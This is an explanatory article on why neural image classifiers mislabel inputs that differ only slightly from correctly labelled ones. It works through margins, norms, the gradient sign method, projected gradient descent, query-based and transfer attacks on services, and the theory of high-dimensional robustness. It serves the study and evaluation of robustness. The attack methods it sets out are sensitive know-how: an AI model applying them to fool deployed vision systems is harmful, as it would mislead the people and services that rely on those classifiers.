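# Why classifiers fail on inputs almost identical to ones they get right

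## Classifiers, decision boundaries and inputs that differ only slightly

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. Image classifiers built on neural networks label ordinary photographs very accurately, but a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which Google's GoogLeNet network labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Moving the numbers that make up the image up or down by 0.007 changed the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence.

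By itself, the change looks like coloured static, not a faint gibbon, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with only 8.2% confidence. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, adds that the network takes in 32-bit numbers and that the change is too fine to alter the 8-bit version of the image in the publication. The two pandas on the printed page therefore have identical pixel values. Changes large enough to be stored in an ordinary image file can also cause errors. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a later network, Inception v3, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which such a file does store.

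### From pixel values to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. An ordinary image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest step a file can record becomes 1/255.

A neural network turns this list into a label through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The last layer produces one number for each possible label, the label's score (many papers say "logit").

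A formula named softmax then converts scores into confidences. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the confidence in label i is

e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

The confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the label with the highest confidence. For one photograph of a great white shark in *Information Security and Privacy in the Digital World* (2024), the confidences were 0.8188 for great white shark, 0.0532 for sea lion and 0.0376 for gray whale. For a tiger shark, the correct label had the highest confidence with only 0.3484. Both answers count as correct, since the label alone does not show how close the other confidences were. A confidence is also not a measured chance of being right, as the 99.3% for "gibbon" shows.

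### The boundary, the margin and the gradient

An image stored as 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a map. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label. A decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the boundary between two labels as the points where their scores are equal, and the distance from an image to the nearest boundary as the length of the shortest change that alters its label.

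The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. (Some authors use the word for the distance to the boundary instead.) With softmax, the difference between two scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their confidences, so the great white shark's margin is ln(0.8188/0.0532), or about 2.7. The panda's margin must have been at least 0.3 before the change, since no other label could have had more than the remaining 42.3% of confidence. Afterwards it was −4.9 or lower, which put the altered image well past the point where the label switched.

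How much an image can change before it crosses the boundary depends on its margin and how quickly the scores change with the input. The gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input value changes. For example, a toy classifier with two input values, a and b, might have a margin of 3a + 4b − 5. At a = 2 and b = 1, the margin is 5. The gradient is (3, 4), whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by that length, which is 1. Lowering a by 0.6 and b by 0.8 reaches the boundary. A step of the same length in any other direction falls short, and a step at right angles to the gradient leaves the margin unchanged. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, so dividing the margin by the gradient's length gives only an estimate of the distance.

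Training relies on gradients too. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an example, commonly minus the logarithm of its confidence in the correct label (0.55 for the original panda, at least 4.9 for the altered one). Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to bring it down. Goodfellow and colleagues kept the weights fixed and computed how the loss changes with each input value. They then moved every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

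change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input).

For the panda, ε was 0.007 and a single step was enough. They attributed this to thousands of small pushes adding up in a network that responds almost linearly. Variants of the method aim for a particular wrong label. The 2023 demonstration in *Can We Rely on AI?* started with an image of a golden retriever that the network SqueezeNet had labelled correctly, and produced a near-identical copy that was labelled "cabbage butterfly". The only significant change to the stock demonstration code was the name of the target.

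### How large is a small change?

A perturbation is the difference between an original input and its altered copy. A test of robustness needs a limit on its size, the perturbation budget ε, and a norm, which is a rule for measuring size. Three norms dominate the literature:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
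- The L0 norm is the number of values that changed.

Carlini and Wagner count L0 by pixel, so changing one or more of a pixel's three colour values counts as one change. Here, L0 is the number of individual values changed.

Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks on three image datasets that are used throughout this field. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, and the usual version has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes.

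A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose that every one of them moves by 8/255, or eight steps on the scale of an image file. The L∞ size is 8/255, about 0.031. The L2 length is 0.031 times the square root of 3,072, about 1.74, and the L0 count is 3,072. Other changes to a picture of that size come out quite differently:

| Change, with values running from 0 to 1 | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
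|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| One value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black and white stripes one pixel wide slide sideways by one pixel | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |

The single altered value is the smaller change under L2 and L0, but about thirty times as large as the other under L∞. In the contrived example of the striped picture, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, which is the largest change possible, yet a person would still see the same stripes. Norms are an imperfect measure of visual similarity, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Researchers use them as much for convenience and precedent as for how closely they match human sight.

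### Chosen, random and natural changes

Changes of the same size can have very different effects depending on where they come from. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose to make the classifier err, without changing the correct label. Random noise is drawn from a probability distribution without regard to the classifier. Gaussian noise, for example, is made by adding an independent draw from a bell curve to each pixel. Natural changes include corruptions, which are degradations caused by cameras, weather or file processing, such as blur, fog and compression. They also include ordinary differences, such as a view shifted by one pixel. The categories overlap a little. A camera in poor light produces something like Gaussian noise, so *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists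 it as a corruption.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which brought adversarial examples to wide attention, already showed the gap between chosen and random changes. Researchers had been deliberately fooling spam filters since at least 2004, according to a timeline in Goodfellow's lecture slides (2016), and the 2013 paper found that changes people can hardly see could fool image classifiers too. Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that would produce it while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The search succeeded for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one set of pictures, the ImageNet classifier AlexNet labelled every altered image "ostrich".

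"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also compares these changes with random noise. For one small MNIST network, chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) caused an error on every digit. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, which is larger, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of digits. With noise of 1.0, which left the digits hardly readable, about half the answers were still correct.

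Fawzi and colleagues later explained why. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction that leads straight to the boundary, so only about 1/√d of a random step's length counts towards crossing it. To change the label, random noise must therefore be roughly √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that does so, or about 28 times for MNIST and 55 times for CIFAR-10. The proof assumes that the boundary does not bend too sharply, but the estimates agreed closely with measurements on deep networks. A classifier can therefore pass a demanding noise test even if every image in the test is very near a boundary.

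Szegedy and colleagues also found that changes made to fool one network can fool another, which any explanation has to account for. They trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data, made changes to fool one, and enlarged those changes to 0.1 per pixel. The enlarged changes made the other network misclassify 43% of digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. This effect, called transfer, suggests that the errors are not merely quirks of a single trained network. Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples are scattered through the input space as rational numbers are among the reals, close to every image but almost never met by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues disputed this a year later, after finding that the errors fill broad, continuous regions.

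Passing a test with chosen changes does not show that a classifier will handle natural ones either. Fog alters many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a classifier could withstand every perturbation within that L∞ budget and still fail on a foggy photograph. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites an argument that resistance to small added perturbations and resistance to rotations and shifts are separate properties. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions a classifier is likely to meet, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a budget, so a classifier can do well on the first and very badly on the second. For slight natural changes they use a third measure, based only on whether the label stays the same, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer to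 both copies of an image counts as stable.

### The correct label and two kinds of accuracy

All of these tests, except the one that checks only for stability, assume that the correct label stays the same after the change. This assumption is hard to dispute for the smallest changes. Szegedy and colleagues observe that imperceptible changes do not normally alter what an image shows, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences too small for the sensor or file to record.

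Larger budgets need a separate justification. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range. They justified it by noting that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink and that people can easily read the altered digits. The same budget would be much harder to justify for a colour photograph. There is also some evidence that adversarial changes can be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reports that changes optimised against several models at once sometimes look more meaningful to humans, with a cat beginning to resemble a dog. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging perturbations from many networks revealed recognisable shapes, including frogs. If a perturbation adds a recognisable frog to an image, the label "frog"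 may no longer be an error. This concern seems minor for changes as small as those in the panda image, but serious for changes that people can plainly see.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 test images correctly, but some permitted change causes an error on 40 of those 95. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 55%. The harmful change may differ from image to image, so robust accuracy is a stricter measure than accuracy under any single fixed perturbation. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the budget always includes leaving the image unchanged.

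Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. Under attack with an L∞ budget of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%, so clean accuracy was 98.4% and robust accuracy was 1%. The 1% is exact because the gradient-sign step is provably the most damaging change within the budget for a linear classifier. For deep networks, researchers must usually estimate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier. An attack can miss errors that exist, so the estimate can be too high but not too low.

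## How many tiny changes add up to a wrong answer

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the panda's new label to the combined effect of thousands of small changes to the image. A weighted sum is enough to show how large that effect can get when an attacker chooses the direction of every change.

### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

The simplest classifier for two labels multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products:

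score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

It gives one label when the score is above some threshold and the other label when it is below. Suppose that each value may move by at most ε. Moving xᵢ up by ε changes the score by ε × wᵢ, so the way to raise the score is to move a value up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. Every value then adds ε × |wᵢ|, and the whole shift is

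ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No other change within the L∞ budget can raise the score more, because each value can contribute at most ε × |wᵢ|. To lower the score, the attacker reverses all the signs. The score shifts by ε times the average size of a weight times n, the number of values, so the shift grows with n even though the limit on each value stays the same.

If an input has 3,072 values, every weight is 0.01 in size (some positive, some negative) and ε = 8/255, changing one value by ε shifts the weighted sum by about 0.0003137. When every change has the same sign as its weight, the total shift is 0.0003137 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the shifts cancel. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of values, so it is 0.0003137 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The aligned changes shift the sum about 55 times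 (√3,072) as much as the random ones, although every value changes by the same amount in both cases.

A change of 0.96 in the score can switch the label. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between the two labels, as in logistic regression, a classifier that is 70% confident in the correct label has a score of 0.85. The aligned change lowers the score to −0.12, which reduces the confidence to 47% and switches the label. A typical random change moves the confidence by less than half a percentage point.

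A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. With the same weights, the aligned shift would be about 47 and the random one about 0.12, a ratio of about 388.

The aligned shift grows more slowly if the weights shrink as the number of values grows, and it does not grow at all if they shrink in proportion to 1/n. Whether larger images are easier to attack therefore depends on how training affects the size of the weights, which is discussed again below in the argument about inevitability. The ratio of 55 is the most favourable case for the attacker because it assumes weights of equal size. The ratio is smaller if a few large weights dominate the sum.

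Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect a sort of "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. A weighted sum responds only to the part of the input that lines up with the weights. A faint pattern that lines up well can therefore affect the sum more than a much stronger pattern that doesn't, such as the visible shape of an animal.

### The gradient sign method

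A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that ordinary networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. They reasoned that designers deliberately choose nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common neuron today, the ReLU, passes a positive total on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. S-shaped neurons flatten out at both ends, but designers usually tune networks so that these neurons operate mostly in the straight middle part.

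If a network is roughly linear near an image, the gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights. In symbols, the gradient sign method that changed the panda's label is

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y)),

where ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss for the image x and its correct label y. Working backwards through the layers gives every rate at once, for about the cost of one step of ordinary training.

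For small changes, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute rates. This is the earlier formula with rates in place of weights.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this single step made a shallow softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network (a deep network whose neurons each output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of altered images at ε = 0.1. That ε is not comparable with 8/255, because preprocessing had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

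Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for the linear explanation. The evidence is fair but not decisive, since a strongly curved function can also have a gradient that points towards an error. Measurements of how errors depend on the number of changeable values, described below, test the explanation more directly. The explanation also does not imply that deep networks must fail. Unlike a shallow linear model, a network with enough neurons can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still gives different images different labels, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

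### Projected gradient descent

One step is enough only if the gradient at the original image remains a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. In a curved network it may not be. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each of them. With a step size α that is smaller than ε, one round is

x(t+1) = P( x(t) + α × sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ),

where t counts the rounds and P is the projection, which brings the image back into the permitted range. For an L∞ budget the projection is simple. It resets any value that has moved more than ε from its original to exactly ε away, and any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest of those limits.

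For example, a pixel value might start at 100 on the scale of 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. If its rate stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection then holds it there. If the rate turns negative after the second step because other pixels have changed, the value goes back from 104 to 102. The extra rounds help only to the extent that the network is not linear. For a purely linear classifier, no rate ever changes sign, so PGD ends up exactly where the single step does, provided it has enough rounds to reach the edge.

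Under an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α. If the total change exceeds ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. Researchers often start the search at a random point within the budget and repeat it several times, keeping any run that produces an error. A run that finds no error is weak evidence that none exists, so researchers often evaluate classifiers with a collection of different searches, such as AutoAttack.

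Resistance to one-step attacks has misled researchers about how well defences work. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) recount in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that training on gradient-sign examples made networks resist the gradient sign method, but attacks with several steps soon broke them. Their own experiments used PGD with 100 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

### Searching without the gradient, and transfer

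Computing a gradient requires the network's weights, which the owner of a commercial service does not usually publish. An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores can estimate the gradient by raising one value slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the two scores to see how fast the score changes with that value. Repeating this for every value in a CIFAR-10 picture takes 6,144 queries per step, so practical methods test random patterns of changes to many pixels at once and keep those that reduce the score of the correct label. When the service returns only a label, the attacker can start with a picture that already has the wrong label, move it towards the original until the label is about to switch back, and then search along the boundary for points closer to the original.

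Another way is to attack a model of one's own and hope that the result transfers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports transfer between two maxout networks on MNIST, one trained normally and the other trained on gradient-sign examples. All the attacks were single steps with the gradient sign method:

| Network that supplied the gradient | Errors of the normally trained network | Errors of the adversarially trained network |
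|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 40.9% | 17.9% |

Transfer is far from complete, but an error rate of 40.9% is very high for a network that misclassifies only about 1% of unaltered digits. In the right-hand column, changes made for the other network did slightly more harm to the adversarially trained network (19.6%) than changes made from its own gradient (17.9%). Its own gradient therefore did not lead to the most damaging changes within the budget, and an evaluation based on that gradient alone would have overstated the network's robustness. A later section discusses why separately trained networks share errors, which is a question about the features they learn.

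### Noise that is only partly random

The coin-toss example shows why random changes do so little to a weighted sum. Fawzi and colleagues, whose factor of √d for random noise in d dimensions appeared in the last section, also worked out what happens between random noise and an unrestricted attack. They picked m directions at random in the space of images, then let an attacker choose the best combination of them. With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d the attacker can change the image in any direction.

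If an attacker can change an input only along m randomly chosen directions out of d, the shortest change that flips the label is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier, this is because only the part of the gradient that lies within those m directions helps the attacker. On average, that part has m/d of the gradient's squared length, so the score changes only about √(m/d) times as fast as it would along the full gradient, and the attacker has to go about √(d/m) times as far.

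Because of the square root, controlling even a few directions greatly shortens the change an attacker needs. An attacker who controls 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one. For a photograph with 150,528 values, random noise has to be about 388 times as long as the shortest change, but ten random directions reduce that to about 123. In one example, Fawzi and colleagues changed a network's label for a cauliflower to "artichoke" using the shortest change, random noise, and a change built from ten random directions. The random noise was easy to see, while the change built from ten directions was much less noticeable. They also built a change using only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes. The network labelled the resulting image "pineapple", though it looked the same as the original.

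For deep networks, the proof needs the boundary between two labels to be nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, taken at the point where that ball is smallest. The radius must be at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary when m is 1% of the dimensions, and at least 15,000 times that distance for fully random noise on CIFAR-10. This is hard to check for a real network in thousands of dimensions. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks looked very flat except at corners where several labels meet, which the condition does not cover.

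The measured distances are more convincing than the slices. On 1,000 test images for each of four networks, the average length of the shortest partly random change was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction, for every m from 1% of the dimensions to all of them. Results for a single random direction vary much more from one draw to the next, as the theory predicts.

These results concern the L2 norm. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended the test to other norms and to the success rate of PGD. In one experiment they attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs but allowed PGD to alter only a random subset of the pixel values. A weighted sum gives a definite prediction for this case. If only a quarter of the values can move, the sum of absolute weights is about a quarter as large, so the attacker needs four times the L∞ budget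 for the same effect. For L2 the prediction is twice the budget, since the factor is a square root. In general, the success rate should depend only on

ε × (share of dimensions that can change)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the number of the norm (2 for L2, infinity for L∞, which makes q equal to 1).

When Godfrey and colleagues rescaled their results in this way, the curves for different shares of the dimensions nearly coincided. They found the same pattern in a small network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. This is probably the best support here for the linear explanation, because a model with no curvature predicted how three real networks would respond. The experiment does not explain where the weights come from, and it varies how many values an attacker may change but not the size of the image. The success rate fell sharply only when the attacker could change fewer than about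 10% of the dimensions, so restricting an attacker to part of the input offers little protection unless that part is small.

### Why large noise can fail to reveal a nearby error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how rarely random noise finds an error that lies close to an image. Take an image at distance r from a flat boundary, and draw noise evenly from a ball of radius R around it, where R is at least r. In n dimensions, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

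½ × (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, noise up to ten times as long as the distance to the boundary has at most a one in ten million chance of crossing it. At five times the distance, the chance is below 10⁻²⁷. The term in brackets is close to 1 in both cases (0.99 and 0.96), but the formula raises it to a power above 1,500.

Sutton and colleagues then tested trained networks. For three datasets of small images, they trained a separate network for each pair of labels, such as aeroplane and cat. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with 1,000 labels. The attack changed each image in a straight line along the gradient at the original image, trying 256 lengths up to an L2 length of 5. For each image where the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random changes and scaled them to multiples of the attack's length. They counted an image as vulnerable to noise if any of the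 2,000 draws changed its label.

| Test images | Clean accuracy | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not computed | not computed | 2.5% |
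| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | not computed | not computed | 1.4% |

The figures for the small images are medians over a selection of label pairs. The noise columns give percentages of the images on which the attack had already fooled the classifier. In the CIFAR-10 row, noise of twice the length failed to fool the classifier on more than 99% of those images, even with 2,000 attempts per image.

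The changes that worked were small. On CIFAR-10, their average L2 length ranged from 0.35 for telling cats from dogs to 1.47 for telling cars from horses, compared with 1.74 for moving every value by 8/255. Much larger random noise rarely changed the label. For one picture of a cat, noise ten times as long as the attack altered some values by more than the full range from black to white, but only 83 of the 2,000 draws changed the label. For a picture of an aeroplane, 4 draws did. A test that adds noise once to each image would very probably have found no error in either.

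At the larger multiples, though, the networks failed more often than the formula allows. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, 2,000 draws at ten times that distance should produce an error for at most about 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but they did so for 40.6%. Part of the reason may be that the attack tried only one direction, so the real distance can be shorter than the one it found. If the boundary were three times closer, roughly 3% of draws would cross it, which is about the rate for the cat. Boundaries that bend towards the image would have a similar effect. The experiments support the general claim that noise is a poor detector, but the exact odds in the theorem do not describe these networks. Noise tests can still be useful, since an error rate high enough to measure helps estimate the distance to the boundary, using a formula given later.

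The theory also has an exception, which occurs when there is no gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues considered two classes that each fill half of a ball, with a flat boundary midway between them. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the chance that random noise causes an error falls towards zero as the number of dimensions, n, grows, because only about 1/√n of the noise's length counts towards crossing the boundary. If there is no gap, the chance stays above zero in any number of dimensions, because most points are themselves only about 1/√n from the boundary. Random tests can therefore miss the errors when there is even a modest gap between the classes.

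Training on random noise does little to protect a classifier against adversarial changes, for the same reason that random noise rarely causes errors. On average, the noise has no component along any particular direction, so it rarely produces a harder example to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and the gradient sign method still caused errors on 86.2% of digits, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Training with uniformly distributed noise gave 90.4%. Sutton and colleagues used stronger noise on CIFAR-10, up to 0.5 per value, and got mixed results. For aeroplanes and cars, the share of images open to attack fell from 86.9% to 74.4%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 96.5% to 89.5%. For cars and birds, the share open to attack rose from 86.1% to 98.3%.

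### Does high dimension make errors inevitable?

In each case so far, having more dimensions has helped the attacker. Some theorists have asked whether any classifier, however it was trained, must have errors near most images when the dimension is high. Shafahi and colleagues proved a result of this kind, but it depends on important conditions.

All possible images with n values between 0 and 1 form a cube with n dimensions and a volume of 1. The theorem assumes that a random image of a given class, say "cat", comes from a probability distribution over this cube whose density never exceeds some finite number U. If cats were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, its smallest possible value. The more tightly they cluster, the larger U becomes. The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels at most half of the cube "cat", a condition that at most one class can break. Then, with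 probability at least

1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε),

a random cat is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a point with another label.

The proof rests on a fact about volume in high dimensions, which is easiest to picture on a sphere. Take any region that covers half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and add every point on the surface within a distance of 0.1. Whatever the region's shape, the enlarged version covers all but about a ten-millionth of the surface. A similar rule holds for the cube. If the label "cat" covers at most half of the cube, the other labels cover at least half, and nearly every point lies close to a point with one of those labels. Only in a tiny volume is an image labeled "cat" safe from small changes that would alter its label. Many members of a class can fit in so small a volume only if the class is tightly clustered.

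The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on U. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the theorem implies that at least 99.97% of cats are misclassified or vulnerable. A change of length 1 is smaller than the 8/255 change, which has length 1.74. But if the cats are spread evenly over a smaller cube that covers half the range of each value, then U for CIFAR-10 is 2 to the power 3,072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε exceeds about 18. A change that long alters a typical value by about a third of its full range. Real photographs are far more clustered than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

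The result for L∞ is weaker still. The formula is the same as for L2, but an L∞ change can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty when U is large. Shafahi and colleagues showed that a better proof could not improve the formula much, because some regions of the cube come close to its limit. A classifier can also avoid the theorem by answering "don't know" on most of the cube, but an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into that region.

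Another reason the theorem doesn't show a flaw specific to neural networks is that it holds for every way of dividing the cube into labels, including the correct one. If it put nearly every cat within some small distance of a different label, people's own labels would also have to change within that distance. Where people see no change, the classes are probably too clustered for the theorem to apply at that distance.

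Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension with a thought experiment in which each pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a digit grows from 784 values to 3,136, but the task stays the same. They proved that if every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length ε with some probability, then every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length b × ε with the same probability, and the reverse also holds. The enlarged image is also b times as long under L2, so the best possible robustness, relative to the size of the image, does not change.

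A classifier can achieve this by averaging each block back into a single pixel and then applying the original classifier. In the weighted sum from the start of this section, averaging blocks of four would turn 3,072 weights of 0.01 into 12,288 weights of 0.0025. The sum of the absolute weights stays the same, and so does the shift of 0.96. According to the linear argument, larger inputs are more fragile only if training fails to spread the weights out like this.

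With ordinary training, networks for the enlarged digits were much easier to fool than networks for the originals. With adversarial training on PGD examples, the change needed to fool a network doubled each time the image width doubled, roughly as the proof predicts. Higher dimension alone therefore does not make networks easier to fool, at least for these digits. However, enlarging an image adds no detail, whereas a larger photograph usually contains texture that a smaller one lacks, so the experiment leaves open whether real high-resolution tasks are harder to make robust.

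Photograph classifiers may be easier to fool than digit classifiers for reasons other than the pixel count. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072, and both tasks have ten labels, yet the CIFAR-10 network was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the pictures, which would mean a smaller U and a lower ceiling on robustness. That is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody knows the distribution of natural photographs well enough to calculate U. Researchers can be sure of the ceiling only in tasks where they constructed the data and the correct rule themselves.

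## Why simple tasks with a known correct rule can still fail

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a simple classification task from two spheres, one inside the other. The correct rule compares a single number with a threshold. A network that labelled millions of random test points without a mistake still misclassified points close to typical ones.

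### Two concentric spheres

Each input in this task is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500 dimensions. The point lies in a random direction from the origin, at a distance of either 1 (the inner sphere) or 1.3 (the outer sphere), and the classifier must tell which sphere it is on. Measuring the distance and comparing it with 1.15 gives the right answer every time.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then attacked it with PGD, modified to project the point back onto its own sphere after every step so that the correct label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

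With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors in networks trained the same way. The average distance to an error settled at about 0.7 with 100 dimensions and about 0.18 with 500.

A simpler network makes the reason easier to see. Its neurons square their weighted sums, and after a rotation of the axes its score is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1.

The network labels a point "outer" when its score is positive, and it is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. It learned a perfect rule from an unlimited supply of training points, but with one million points, most of its coefficients ended up outside this range. Gilmer and colleagues give two inconsistent counts of the coefficients outside the range, 325 and 394 out of 500, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.

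Even this many wrong coefficients rarely cause an error on a random point, because their effects average out. Suppose 250 coefficients are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4, so all 500 are wrong. On the inner sphere the squares z₁², z₂² and so on add up to 1, and at a random point each group contributes about half of that total. The score is then about 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, which puts the point in the correct class. An error requires three quarters of the total to come from the first group, which happens by chance less than once in 10¹⁶ draws. But an attacker can produce that split by moving a typical point a distance of only 0.26 along the sphere.

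### What the error rate implies about distance

Gilmer and colleagues proved that on the inner sphere any classifier with a given error rate must have errors within a certain average distance, whatever its architecture. In n dimensions that distance is at most about

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. For an accuracy of 99% it is 2.33. In 500 dimensions the formula gives these limits:

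| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.27 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance.

The proof starts with the errors arranged in a single round cap centred on one pole of the sphere, which keeps them as far as possible, on average, from points on the sphere. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so in 500 dimensions the edge of a cap that covers 1% of the surface is only about 0.10 of the radius above the equator. Most points are therefore close to the cap, and any other arrangement of the same size would be even closer on average.

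This theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, whereas the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies even to the correct division of the space. If a classifier does make errors, this theorem explains why they are so near to correctly classified inputs, which leaves the question of why any errors remain.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on this task, using three architectures and five sizes of training set. The largest architecture had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. These networks can therefore become much more robust only by becoming more accurate.

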